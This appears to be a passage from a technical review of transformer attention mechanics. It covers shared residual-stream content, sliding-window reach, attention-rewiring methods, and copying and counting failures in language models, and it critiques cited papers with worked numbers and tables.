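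*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) measured vector lengths in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM. The lengths varied widely between positions in natural text and became nearly uniform only when the input repeated a single token. In natural text, normalisation therefore scales shared content by different amounts at different positions.

Lee and Clark discuss normalisation but do not respond to the objections about queries, the first token and rotary encoding. They cite earlier work showing that normalisation can prevent token vectors from collapsing completely, along with counterexamples where it does not. This addresses whether the vectors become alike, but not whether normalisation lets shared content affect the weights.

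### Whether later layers can remove it

According to Theorem 3.5, the common component "must persist". More precisely, the attention output contains W_V c, which is zero if the value matrix maps c to zero. With several heads and the residual stream included, the common component after an attention block is

c + Wc

where W is the sum of the heads' combined value and output matrices. It grows, shrinks or disappears depending on W. A feed-forward block can also subtract it, since it can learn to write −c at every position. Lee and Clark acknowledge that feed-forward blocks complicate the picture, but they do not discuss value matrices that cancel shared content.

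The full transfer also depends on the attention weights summing to 1. Differential attention subtracts a second set of attention weights from the first. If the second set has a coefficient μ, the combined weights sum to 1 − μ, so the subtraction multiplies the common component by 1 − μ, wherever it came from. This counts against Lee's suggestion that differential attention removes noise only from the current row and not noise that accumulated earlier.

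Transformers can delete content they no longer need. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) constructs layers that write numbers to the residual stream, read them and then reset them to zero. The reset is necessary because the construction applies the same layers repeatedly, and leftover values would interfere with the next round. The paper does not show that training produces such layers.

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied small two-layer networks that sort numbers. In these networks, the first attention layer's output stays in the residual stream after the first feed-forward block has read it. The experimenters subtracted it at that point to test whether later parts of the network still need it. This caused failures in at least five networks, including two whose second attention layer was already known to use more than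 the feed-forward output. Content left in the residual stream may therefore be redundant in one network and useful in another trained on the same task.

Later layers can also have difficulty separating old content from new. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that layer 30 cannot selectively read what layer 3 wrote, because the residual stream contains only the sum of all the outputs. A layer can remove content only if the content occupies directions that the layer can distinguish from the rest.

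### How large the common component is

Neither the lemma nor the theorem gives the size of the common component c, and Lee and Clark do not measure it. They report Dirichlet energy, the average squared distance between token vectors, which was higher in the early and middle layers of their modified model than in a standard one. Dirichlet energy can show that the distinctive parts are shrinking, but it does not depend on c, because adding the same vector to every token leaves the distances unchanged.

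The best evidence on the size of the common component comes from work on low-precision attention. Zhang and colleagues describe each key as "a large bias shared by all tokens" plus a small token-specific signal, and their plots show this in an image model and a video model. In the image model, rounding queries and keys to 8 bits worsened a commonly used error score from 163 to 221, and subtracting the average key first brought it back to 167. With the same rounding method, Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 5.823 to 5.824, with or without the subtraction. Llama's keys may still share a component, but if so, it was too small to cause noticeable rounding errors. In *SageBwd*, by contrast, subtracting the average key was critical for stable low-precision pretraining on 78 billion tokens.

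The part that keys share may be a learned bias that is identical for every text, rather than content that has accumulated along indirect paths. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) links a preference for certain positions to growing similarity between token vectors in LLaMA-3, Gemma and Qwen models, but a fixed bias would also make vectors more similar. To tell these apart, one could compare the shared part across texts, then block attention to possible relay tokens and check whether the portion that varies with the text disappears.

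Even if shared content comes from the text, it may still be relevant. For example, information that a text is in French helps to predict every word. Lee and Clark partly recognise this problem when they suggest that their modified model scored 0.9 points lower on an easy science test because it suppressed useful repetition.

### Unused details in the residual stream

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested how much a model retains that its answer does not need. They showed three vision-language models an image and asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes, simple classifiers or regressions, to predict other properties of the image from the residual stream at the position where the model gives its answer. They also trained probes on just the final scores of "Yes" and "No". The table shows results for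 Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Property | Baseline | Residual stream, best layer | "Yes" and "No" scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 |
| colour, size, material and shape of other objects (accuracy) | 50% | 65–87% | 50% |
| position of the object in the question (accuracy) | 11% | 37% | 11% |
| whether a photograph contains a person (accuracy) | 50% | 94% | 50% |

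The last row comes from a separate set of photographs, with questions about other kinds of objects. The residual stream evidently contains many details that the questions did not ask about. These details can persist without doing much harm because the final matrix gives them almost no effect on the scores for "Yes" and "No", which decide the answer. They do affect the scores of other words. A probe using the scores of several hundred tokens correctly classified whether the photograph contained a person in 92 percent of cases.

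Fedzechkina and colleagues note that probes show only what information is available, not whether the model uses it. The results also do not show how the details reached the answer position or whether the same content was present at other positions. They support the claim that unneeded content persists, but they do not test the cancellation in the attention scores.

### When leftover content causes errors

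Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, found that unneeded content can cause errors even when the model attends to the right token. In the N-back task, a model reads a list of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. The 15 language models tested, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, often answered "match" when the letter had appeared at a neighbouring position instead. In the 2-back task, they wrongly answered "match" in a median of 79 percent of these cases, compared with 4 percent of other non-matches.

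When the models missed a true match, the most important heads had usually attended to the correct position. They attended elsewhere in only 16 percent of misses for N = 2, and in 7 and 8 percent for N = 3 and 4. Gong then compared several interventions by their effect on d′, a measure of how well the model separates matches from non-matches, where 0 means chance:

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
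|---|---|
| sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| halve the letter information at all earlier positions except the target | +0.60 |
| remove random directions instead | −0.03 |
| remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |

Halving the letter information of the other positions helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d′ on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38. Gong explains that sharpening a head does so little because the head may already give nearly all its attention to the target. Sharpening can then remove only the small amount of other content that this head contributes, while many other heads continue to add more.

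However, in 91 to 96 percent of the false alarms caused by a neighbouring letter, the heads gave a neighbouring position more attention than the target. In the 2-back task, a probe could still recognise 95 percent of these false alarms as non-matches, so the model had the information it needed to avoid the error.

These results are the strongest evidence that irrelevant content in the residual stream harms predictions. But Gong subtracted the average over all letters before identifying the letter directions, so the intervention removed exactly what distinguishes one letter from another, not a common component. Attention scores can respond to such differences. The intervention also changed the earlier positions in every layer, so it affected both the information the last token gets from them directly and the information that relay tokens pass on.

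### Dilution by irrelevant tokens

Irrelevant tokens can also weaken relevant content simply by taking a share of the attention. Yu and Zhang (2026), in *TestHallVQA*, derive how this effect might build up over the layers. They define the purity of a token's vector as the proportion of it that comes from relevant tokens. With M relevant and N irrelevant tokens, they estimate the purity after one layer as

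η = b / (b + k(x + x²)), with x = N/M

Here b is a constant above 1 that represents the residual stream, and k is a constant below 1 that accounts for the model's preference for relevant tokens. They argue that each layer multiplies purity by η, so η^L remains after L layers. If η is 0.95, for instance, 24 percent remains after 28 layers.

The formula exaggerates the effect of very long inputs. The term x + x² grows without limit, but the attention weights sum to 1, so irrelevant tokens can at most account for all of the attention output. That output is added to the residual stream and doesn't replace what the stream already carries.

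Yu and Zhang also state that the order of the tokens does not matter. This is wrong for a decoder. They treat irrelevant tokens as permanently free of relevant content, but an irrelevant token can absorb relevant content from earlier tokens and pass it on. Suppose the mixing coefficient λ is 0.1, and every token that can attend to both groups gives each half of its attention. The purity of a relevant last token after 28 layers is then:

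| Order of the tokens | Purity |
|---|---|
| irrelevant tokens first | 24% |
| no causal mask | 53% |
| relevant tokens first | 81% |

The formula η^L is correct for the first row, because the irrelevant tokens cannot attend to anything relevant. In the last row, the relevant tokens come first and take in no irrelevant content, while the irrelevant tokens increasingly carry relevant content forward. Indirect paths therefore add to the dilution when the irrelevant tokens come first and counteract it when the relevant tokens do.

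Yu and Zhang measured the effect of irrelevant material by giving vision-language models questions from scanned exam papers. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 78 percent correctly when given only the relevant pages, about 1.5 on average, and 56 percent when given up to 40 pages. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86 to 66 percent on a smaller sample. The two conditions do not cover the same questions, because only the longest exams had enough pages for the longer one.

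The decline fits the idea of dilution, but a simpler possible explanation is that a model could attend directly to the wrong question and answer that one instead. The prompt named only the number of the question, such as "3(b)ii", and the additional pages came from the same exam. To separate the two explanations, one could add the same irrelevant pages either before or after the relevant ones. Dilution through the layers should cause a larger decline when the irrelevant pages come first.

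## Models trained with other attention patterns

Blocking attention links can cause unusual activations. Researchers can avoid this by training a model with a different attention pattern from the start. However, training also changes all the other weights, so a difference in performance may not come from the paths the designers wanted to change.

### How far stacked windows reach

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it, so tokens farther apart have no direct path between them. The window saves memory during text generation because a windowed layer needs the keys and values of only the most recent tokens (see *sliding window attention*).

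With a sliding attention window of w tokens, information from a token outside the window can reach later tokens only through intermediate tokens, moving at most w − 1 positions per layer. Its maximum reach over L layers is therefore L(w − 1) positions, or 31,968 positions for 32 layers and a window of 1,000 tokens. Only one path covers that full distance, the one that takes the longest possible step in every layer, and its weight under uniform attention is 10⁻⁹⁶.

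In *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* (MIT HAN Lab, 2025), Guangxuan Xiao argued that a sliding-window model's effective reach is a small multiple of the window size w, regardless of depth, because repeated averaging dilutes information and residual connections make it decay exponentially. The derivation, summarised in *what i've been reading* (2025), assumes uniform attention.

Without residual connections, the random walk described earlier moves back 0 to w − 1 positions in each layer. After L layers, the total distance roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.29w√L. In the example, this is about 1,600 positions, so the weight is spread over thousands of tokens and none gets more than about 0.025 percent.

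Each position in a causal model attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the centre of the curve lies L(w − 1)/2 positions before the destination, or about 16,000 in the example. Averaging therefore dilutes the influence of distant tokens without confining it to nearby ones. The derivation takes twice the standard deviation as the effective reach, which would grow only with the square root of depth, but the standard deviation measures the curve's width, not its distance from the destination.

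In the derivation, each attention step in a model with residual connections multiplies influence by a factor λ, assumed to be between 0.01 and 0.1. Covering a distance d requires at least d/w steps, where w is the window size, so influence should fall as λ^(d/w). For λ = 0.1, it would drop to 1 percent at a distance of two windows, regardless of the number of layers.

This leaves out the number of ways to choose the layers in which the steps happen. Ten attention steps contribute a factor of 10⁻¹⁰, but a 32-layer model has 64.5 million ways to choose ten layers. Including the factor of 0.9 for each of the other 22 layers, the probability of exactly ten steps is 0.06 percent. More layers therefore do extend the reach, as the path weights for λ = 0.1 and uniform attention show:

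| Layers | Maximum reach | Average distance | Weight from more than one window back | Weight from more than two windows back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16w | 0.8w | 32% | 6% |
| 32 | 32w | 1.6w | 69% | 31% |
| 64 | 64w | 3.2w | 96% | 80% |

Still, the average distance is only 5 percent of the maximum reach, L(w − 1), so Xiao is right that stacked windows reach much less far than that maximum. If λ differs between layers, the average distance is (w − 1)/2 times the sum of λ over all layers. Where λ falls with depth, as in most of the models Herasimchyk and colleagues measured, later layers add less to the average distance than early ones.

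In the limit of infinite depth, even a windowed network without residual connections collapses onto the first token. Wu and colleagues prove that the share of any later source token j is at most

C(1 − (j − 1)ε^m)^(t/(2m)), with m = ⌈(n − 1)/(w − 1)⌉

where t is the number of layers after the first and m is the number of steps needed to cross a text of n tokens. A path of m steps has a guaranteed weight of only ε^m, so a narrower window slows the collapse. For 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, m is 101 and ε^m is at most 10⁻³⁰³. The actual collapse is much faster than this bound suggests, but walking back through such a text would still take about 200 attention steps on average, or 2,000 layers if λ = 0.1.

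### Windowed layers combined with full attention

Many recent models combine windowed layers with full-attention layers. Even one full-attention layer gives every earlier token a direct path to later ones. A windowed layer can first gather the context around the source, which may involve a nearby relay token, and the full-attention layer can then move the result to the destination in one long step.

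*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) finds that the full-attention layers do most of the long-range retrieval in these models, while the windowed layers mainly affect how fast the full-attention layers learn to do it. With a wide window, the model can often predict the next word from nearby text, so training puts less pressure on the full-attention layers to find distant information. Heads that retrieve distant information therefore develop faster when the windows are small. According to the paper, the choice of windowed or other efficient layers affects the speed of this learning more than the final performance.

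*Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* reports a similar effect in models that combine windowed attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. Larger windows made these models worse at long texts, as they did for models that alternate windowed and full attention. Very small windows, however, hurt performance even on short texts.

Wider windows reduce the number of steps needed to relay information from distant tokens, so they should help if relays across windows carry most of that information. The opposite result suggests that models learn to rely on another route when one is available. It does not show how well a model with only windowed layers could learn to use relays.

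### Runway-aware rewiring

Lee and Clark keep all the links of full attention but weaken some of them to try to prevent the cascade of redundant content they predict. They assume that the token just before the destination is a good summary of what has accumulated along indirect paths. They reason that if an earlier token is similar to this preceding token, its content has already arrived indirectly, so the destination needs less direct attention to it.

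Their method, runway-aware rewiring, computes a coefficient for each earlier token m:

r(t, m) = sigmoid(v_(t−1) · v_m / √d)

Here v is the value vector from one of the layer's attention heads, d is its length, and the sigmoid function turns the similarity into a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the attention weight by 1 − r and divides by the new total, so the weights again sum to 1:

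a′(t, m) = a(t, m)(1 − r(t, m)) / Σ a(t, j)(1 − r(t, j))

All heads in the layer use the same coefficients. The destination itself, the token before it and the first token of the text are exempt, so their factor is 1. Suppose the fifth token of a text gives each of the five tokens 20 percent of its attention, and the scaled similarity to token 4 is 2 for token 2 and −2 for token 3:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
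|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Factor 1 − r | 1 (exempt) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 (exempt) | 1 (exempt) |
| New weight | 25% | 3% | 22% | 25% | 25% |

The similarity alone is not enough to determine its cause, because two occurrences of the same word can have similar value vectors even if no information has passed between them.

### Results of the rewired models

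Lee and Clark trained standard and rewired models with about 50 to 750 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text. Most training texts were 1,024 tokens long. Rewiring lowered the validation loss from 3.255 to 3.238 in a 12-layer model and from 2.905 to 2.894 in a 24-layer model. The improvement grew with the length of the training texts.

The difference was much larger in a retrieval test where the model had to repeat a five-digit passkey hidden in ordinary text. At 1,280 tokens, a rewired model with about 450 million parameters gave the correct key over 60 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for the standard model. At 1,216 tokens, the standard model was least accurate when the key was in the middle of the text, while the rewired model's accuracy depended much less on position. The models were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so these results mainly show how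 they handle texts longer than those used in training.

On books from the PG-19 dataset, both models also became much worse beyond the training length:

| Text length | Loss, standard | Loss, rewired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| 2,048 tokens | 5.58 | 5.34 |
| 4,096 tokens | 7.07 | 6.80 |

Results on multiple-choice tests were mixed. The largest rewired model scored 26.1 percent on difficult science questions, compared with 24.7 percent for the standard model, but random guessing among four answers would give 25 percent. The rewired model scored higher by 0.7 points or less on three other tests and 0.9 points lower on easy science questions.

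Rewiring adds no parameters, but it reduced training speed by 31 percent and generation speed by 10 percent. In the time needed to train the rewired model, the standard model could process 46 percent more tokens, and the extra training might lower its loss more than rewiring would. Lee and Clark acknowledge that the method may not be worthwhile when computing power for training is limited. They also show that multiplying a weight by 1 − r is equivalent to adding log(1 − r) to its score before softmax, so a faster implementation may be possible.

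### Was the cascade the cause?

The improvement does not show that accumulated redundant content harmed the standard models. The new weights still sum to 1, so rewiring can reduce common content in an attention step only by moving attention to the first token, which lacks this content. Rewiring could also slow the build-up of common content by reducing mixing in earlier layers, but Lee and Clark did not measure this.

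The coefficients are not well suited to detecting a common component either, because it adds the same amount to the similarity of every earlier token. When the similarities are large, 1 − r is approximately e^(−similarity), so the added amount cancels among the tokens that rewiring can weaken. It still moves attention from these tokens to the three exempt ones.

The exemptions alone could affect performance. For a token with zero similarity, r is 1/2, so rewiring halves its weight before renormalisation, while the exempt tokens keep theirs. The method therefore shifts weight towards the first token, the preceding token and the destination even when nothing in the text is redundant. The model can learn to offset this shift through its attention scores, but it may also benefit from it.

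On average, rewiring weakened attention to early tokens the most, much as a distance penalty would. To test whether such a penalty could explain the improvement, Lee and Clark trained standard models with ALiBi. Their losses, 3.280 and 2.917, were higher than those of the standard models with rotary encoding. But ALiBi replaced rotary encoding in these models, whereas the rewired models kept it. A better control would add a distance penalty to a model with rotary encoding. The 12-layer rewired model's advantage over ALiBi is also unclear in size, because its loss is given as 3.195 in this comparison and 3.238 in another.

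Comparing each token with the average of all preceding tokens, instead of the one just before the destination, left the losses almost unchanged, at 3.240 and 2.894. The method therefore does not depend on the preceding token being an especially good summary. A stricter test would keep the exemptions and the sizes of the coefficients but assign them to the wrong earlier tokens. If the improvement disappeared, similarity would have to matter. Linking the improvement to indirect paths would also require showing that the content of the weakened tokens had reached the destination through relays.

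### The Forgetting Transformer

Two other methods also weaken attention in response to the text, but neither depends on the cascade argument. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, add a forget gate to every head. Each token computes a number f between 0 and 1 from its own vector. The model then multiplies the attention from t to s, before normalisation, by

F(t, s) = f_(s+1) × f_(s+2) × … × f_t

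If every gate is 0.9, attention to a token ten positions back falls to 35 percent of what it would be without gating. A single gate of 0.01 at the start of a new topic reduces attention to all earlier tokens by a factor of 100. ALiBi is the special case in which each head has one fixed gate value.

If the forget gates are the same in all layers, a path through a relay token has the same total penalty as a direct path, before normalisation, because F(t, m) × F(m, s) = F(t, s) for any relay token m between s and t. In practice, gates differ between heads and layers. Lin and colleagues show one head that attends almost entirely to nearby tokens and another that attends across the whole text.

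With 360 million parameters and training texts of 16,384 tokens, the gate lowered perplexity whether or not the model also had rotary encoding:

| | No forget gate | Forget gate |
|---|---|---|
| No rotary encoding | 29.30 | 7.25 |
| Rotary encoding | 7.49 | 7.19 |

Gates that depended on the text worked better than gates that were the same for every text, whether fixed or learned. This supports the view that distance alone is a poor basis for deciding what to ignore. Larger gated models, with 760 million parameters, found a sentence hidden in a long text with near-perfect accuracy when the text was within the training length. The standard transformer also did so in the easier version of the test. On a set of 14 long-text tasks, the gated and standard models performed about equally.

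The gate helped more when the training texts were longer, and less when the models were larger and trained on more data. If the same applies to rewiring, it may help current large models less than it helped the models tested, which had at most 750 million parameters.

Lin and colleagues also found that retrieval beyond the training length depended on the learning rate and the number of training tokens, and that more training often made it worse. The passkey results of the rewired models may also depend on these training choices. Lee and Clark repeated the test ten times, but their error bars do not reflect how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

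### Selective Attention

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, let tokens reduce the attention that later tokens give to a particular source. They reuse the scores of one head as a measure of how strongly each token k wants to mask an earlier token s. After setting negative scores to zero, they subtract the accumulated masking from the attention scores of every head in the layer:

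score′(t, s) = score(t, s) − Σ S(k, s), with the sum over s < k < t

Tokens cannot mask themselves or the first token. The sum can only grow, so a masked token does not become easier to attend to later.

Selective Attention is useful when new information replaces old. In one test, models read a series of assignments such as "x=1; x=3" and had to give the latest value of a variable. A three-layer model with Selective Attention reached 100 percent accuracy in under 1,000 training steps. The standard model had 26 percent accuracy after 1,000 steps and reached 100 percent only by the end of training, after 65,536 steps. When the test texts used only two different values instead of up to 1,000, the standard model's accuracy fell to 70 percent, while the Selective Attention model's stayed at 100 percent.

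On web text, the method reduced the loss of a 12-layer model from 2.68 to 2.63. At several model sizes, a standard transformer needed about twice as many attention heads to match one that used the method. These numbers are not directly comparable with those of the rewired models, which used a different vocabulary and much less training data.

Masking can increase a model's reliance on indirect paths. Leviathan and colleagues reuse an attention head to mask earlier tokens, because a token is often no longer needed once another has absorbed its content. In their example, the last part of the name "Barack Obama" masks the earlier parts. Later tokens can then read the whole name from its last token, which relays the information much as the last token of a subject does in Geva and colleagues' experiments.

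The model also worked when heavily masked tokens were deleted from memory. With 2,048-token texts, it needed only an eighth of the usual attention memory to match the standard model. An additional training objective reduced this to 1/47. Most links to earlier tokens are therefore unnecessary for the average prediction, either because intermediate tokens already carry the content or because it was never needed. Each layer keeps its own selection, so a token deleted in one layer may still be available in another.

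The three methods differ in what determines the penalty:

| | What weakens attention from t to s | Can the penalty shrink for later tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting Transformer | gates of the tokens after s, up to t | no |
| Selective Attention | scores that the tokens between s and t give s in one head | no |
| Runway-aware rewiring | similarity between s and the token before t | yes |

All three methods improve language modelling, but only rewiring uses similarity to estimate what has arrived indirectly, so plausibly any additional way to ignore tokens based on the text would help. Lee and Clark discuss the other two methods but did not train them alongside their own, so their experiments do not show whether measuring similarity to the preceding token has an advantage over them.

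Rewiring, like masking, weakens direct paths to content that may already have arrived through relays. Even if rewiring works as intended, that would show only that receiving the same content twice is wasteful, not that the indirect copy was harmful.

### Adding paths from later to earlier tokens

Text embeddings represent a whole text as one vector for uses such as search. The causal mask prevents early tokens from using later context, even though the whole text is available from the start. Echo embedding, an existing remedy, repeats the text so that tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. In *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) blocked the second copy's attention to the first, and the average score on sentence-similarity tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

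Their own method avoids doubling the text by adding relay tokens to an existing model, without any training:

1. Split the text into blocks, usually single sentences, and insert an empty summary token before each block. Add one more summary token per block at the beginning of the text.
2. Before each layer after the first, copy the vector of each block's last token to the summary token before that block, and from there to the corresponding token at the beginning.
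3. Run the layer as usual. Every token in the text can now attend to a summary of every block, including later ones.
4. Stop at a chosen middle layer and average the token vectors to obtain the embedding.

The last token of a sentence collects information from the sentence, and the copying step copies it back to where earlier tokens can read it. Splitting at the ends of sentences worked better than splitting at regular intervals with the same number of summary tokens. This suggests that tokens at the end of a sentence already partly summarise it.

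### Averaging compared with reading the last token

Ding and colleagues average the vectors because, they argue, the last token's vector alone is more prone to over-squashing. They support this by bounding how sensitive each option is to source token i. The bound is K · A(n, i) for the last token's vector and (K/n) · Σ A(j, i), summed over all positions j, for the average. A contains the combined path weights over all layers, and K is a constant that depends on depth.

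Each row of A sums to 1, so both bounds add up to the same total, K, over all source tokens. Averaging only divides this total differently. In the earlier example with three tokens, two layers and λ = 1/2, the shares are:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| last token | 31.9% | 23.6% | 44.4% |
| average of all tokens | 58.6% | 26.6% | 14.8% |

Averaging helps the first two tokens but hurts the last, so the bound does not show that averaging is better in general. Its clearest advantage is that each token contributes to the average from its own position, without passing through attention. Ding and colleagues also describe the bound for the average as largely independent of depth, apart from K. But when a deep network collapses onto its first token, every row of A collapses onto that token, so averaging the rows cannot prevent it.

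Their search experiments show how much the choice of vector matters. The table gives the average score over seven datasets, where 100 would be a perfect ranking of the search results:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| last token | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| average of all tokens | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| average, with one summary token for the whole text | 19.8 | 24.5 |
| average, with summary tokens for each sentence | 24.8 | 25.9 |
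| last token, with one summary token and a prompt asking for a one-word summary | 7.8 | 27.4 |

Most of the improvement over the plain last token comes from averaging. The summary tokens add less, and part of that gain may come from stopping at a middle layer, which the plain average does not do. Over-squashing cannot fully explain the last token's poor results, because Gemma's last token did better than any average when given a suitable prompt (last row). Without one, its vector may contain mainly what the model needs to predict the next word, which is not necessarily useful for search.

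Longer documents give better evidence that a single relay token can hold too little information. On four datasets with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, Gemma's average score was 34.5 without summary tokens, 18.5 with one and 35.7 with one per sentence. At 512 tokens, using a single summary token had not lowered the score. But Mistral's score did not drop in this way on long texts, so the limit does not apply equally to all models.

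The method reduces performance on short texts. On sentence-similarity tasks, Mistral scored 53.6 with a summary for each sentence, compared with 68.5 for the last-token method with a prompt and one summary token.

Ding and colleagues also tested NV-Embed-v2, an embedding model without a causal mask, so its tokens can already attend to later ones. Adding the sentence summaries still raised its score from 45.1 to 47.3 on one search dataset and by about 1.6 points on two others. These gains cannot come from giving tokens access to information that a causal mask had blocked.

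## Copying, counting and retrieval by position

Deployed language models make mistakes that depend on where information appears in a text, and several researchers attribute these mistakes to the number of paths from each token to the last one. Models tend to copy early tokens more reliably and retrieve less from the middle, which fits the path counts. But both patterns also fit explanations in which most of the information reaches the last token through direct attention.

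### Copying and counting in Gemini 1.5

Barbero and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a row of ones with a single zero at one end and asked for the digit at that end. Gemini answered much more reliably when the zero came first. When the zero came last, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300 digits. Hinting that the answer was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, and so did using a row of alternating ones and zeros.

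Barbero and colleagues attribute the first digit's advantage to its larger number of paths to the end of the prompt. The causal mask could also explain this advantage, even if the model attends directly to the zero. A zero at the start cannot attend to any of the ones, while a zero at the end can attend to hundreds of them, so the vector of the zero at the end may already contain much of their content. The two remedies are also weak evidence about paths, because the hint makes "zero" a more likely answer regardless of the digits in the prompt, and half of the alternating sequence is zeros.

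In the counting tests, Gemini had to add up a row of ones, count the ones in a sequence, or count how often a word occurred in a sentence. Errors grew quickly with length, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step work and included examples. When Gemini counted or added up long rows of ones, its most common answer by far was 100, so its error was relatively small near that length. But in random sequences where 70 percent of the digits were ones, the error grew at around 100 digits. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the model was probably estimating the number rather than counting.

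### Representational collapse

To explain the counting errors, Barbero and colleagues proved a result they call representational collapse. If two texts are identical except that the second repeats the last token once more, such as a row of 300 ones and a row of 301, the final vectors of their last tokens become arbitrarily similar as the texts get longer. This differs from the collapse onto the first token, which happens within a single text as the network gets deeper.

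The proof goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Both last tokens start with the same embedding, because they are the same token.
2. The attention block averages over all the tokens up to that point. If the attention scores stay within a fixed range and the effect of the positional encoding fades with distance, one extra token among n makes less and less difference as n grows. The two averages therefore converge.
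3. The feed-forward block turns similar vectors into similar vectors, so the two last tokens enter the next layer almost equal, and the argument repeats.

Suppose each token's vector is a single number, 0 or 1, and attention is uniform. One text consists of zeros followed by a single 1, and the other is the same text with another 1 added at the end. After one layer, the last token holds its own value plus the average. If the first text has 10 tokens, the results are 1.10 and 1.18. If it has 600, they are 1.0017 and 1.0033. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which has steps of 0.0078 between 1 and 2, so it rounds both 1.0017 and 1.0033 to 1. A model with the same final vector for both texts must give the same count for both, so at least one count is wrong.

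Barbero and colleagues measured this convergence in Gemma 7B, a smaller open model from Google. For rows of ones, the difference between the final vectors had shrunk nearly to the limit of numerical precision by about 50 digits. For random digits, it shrank more slowly. In a prompt to copy a row of ones, commas after every third digit kept the vectors clearly apart.

Representational collapse does not depend on indirect paths, because the averaging happens within a single attention step. In simulations with random vectors, Barbero and colleagues also found it in networks with only one layer, which have no relay tokens. It occurred with all four positional encoding settings they tried, including no encoding.

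The theorem also does not explain why Gemini failed at 300 digits in particular. If one token's attention score is 10 higher than each of 299 others, it receives 98.7 percent of the attention, so softmax does not prevent a head from reading a single digit at this length. Barbero and colleagues also acknowledge that rotary encoding may not meet their condition of fading with distance.

### Copying in models of 2026

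Leading models of 2026 copy long random strings almost perfectly but sometimes fail on repetitive ones. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. When a letter repeated many times in a row, the models sometimes stopped too early or went on too long. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters.

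*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could copy strings made up of two symbols and lists of measurements. All five failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50 percent on longer ones. Three of the five had their reasoning mode switched off or set to low.

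The number of paths cannot explain these failures. Wen and colleagues also varied repetition while keeping the length fixed. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped some symbols at random. The three models they tested became less accurate as more of the blocks stayed intact, even though the number of paths for each position did not change.

A more likely cause is that models find their place by matching context, much like the two-layer mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described. The output position attends to a source token that carries information about its preceding symbols, when those symbols match the ones the model has just written. In a random string usually only one token matches, but in a repetitive string many do, so the relayed information still arrives but no longer identifies a single place.

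A model could instead keep track of positions, but this takes more than one layer. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with rotary encoding, ALiBi or no positional encoding cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols. The distance from an output symbol back to its source depends on the string's length, which a single attention step cannot take into account. Two layers with rotary encoding are enough. The theorem doesn't prove that a relay is necessary, since the output token could gather the position information itself in the first layer.

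Guo and colleagues designed a two-layer model that uses relays. In the first layer, each source token stores its distance from a marker at the start of the string, and each output token stores its distance from the marker where the copy begins. In the second layer, an output token at distance k attends to the source token at distance k + 1. The letter passes directly from the source token to the output token, while information about the start marker reaches the output token through the source tokens and determines which one it attends to.

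They then trained small models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. The table shows how often the models predicted every letter and the end of the string correctly near that limit, when given the correct text so far:

| Model | Layers | Random letters | Moderately repetitive | One letter repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no positional encoding | 6 | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| rotary encoding | 6 | 97% | 81% | 26% |
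| ALiBi | 6 | 99.7% | 93% | 12% |
| distances stored in value vectors | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last model can store distances only as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13, so the pattern repeats every 5,005 tokens. On random strings, its accuracy averaged 98 percent between 2,008 and 5,000 letters but fell to 0.35 percent at 5,008. The sudden drop is strong evidence that the model had learned to use the stored distances. When Guo and colleagues applied the same periods to queries and keys instead of values, the model failed at all three tasks. On strings of one repeated letter, it predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end.

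Guo and colleagues also prove a stricter form of representational collapse for models without positional encoding and for some versions of ALiBi. If such a model adds the softmax terms one by one at limited precision, the sum eventually stops changing. In bfloat16, for example, adding ones stalls at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256. Beyond a certain length, another identical token then does not change the prediction at all, so a model that has copied a long run correctly cannot stop. The proof does not cover rotary encoding or sums kept at full precision, so this effect may not be why current models overrun.

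### Wrong counts despite correct information

A model can give a wrong count even when information about the correct count has reached the last token. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small Llama and Qwen models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Three answered 8 or 14. In one of these, Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe recovered the number of repetitions almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) from the last token's residual stream, starting at the first layer.

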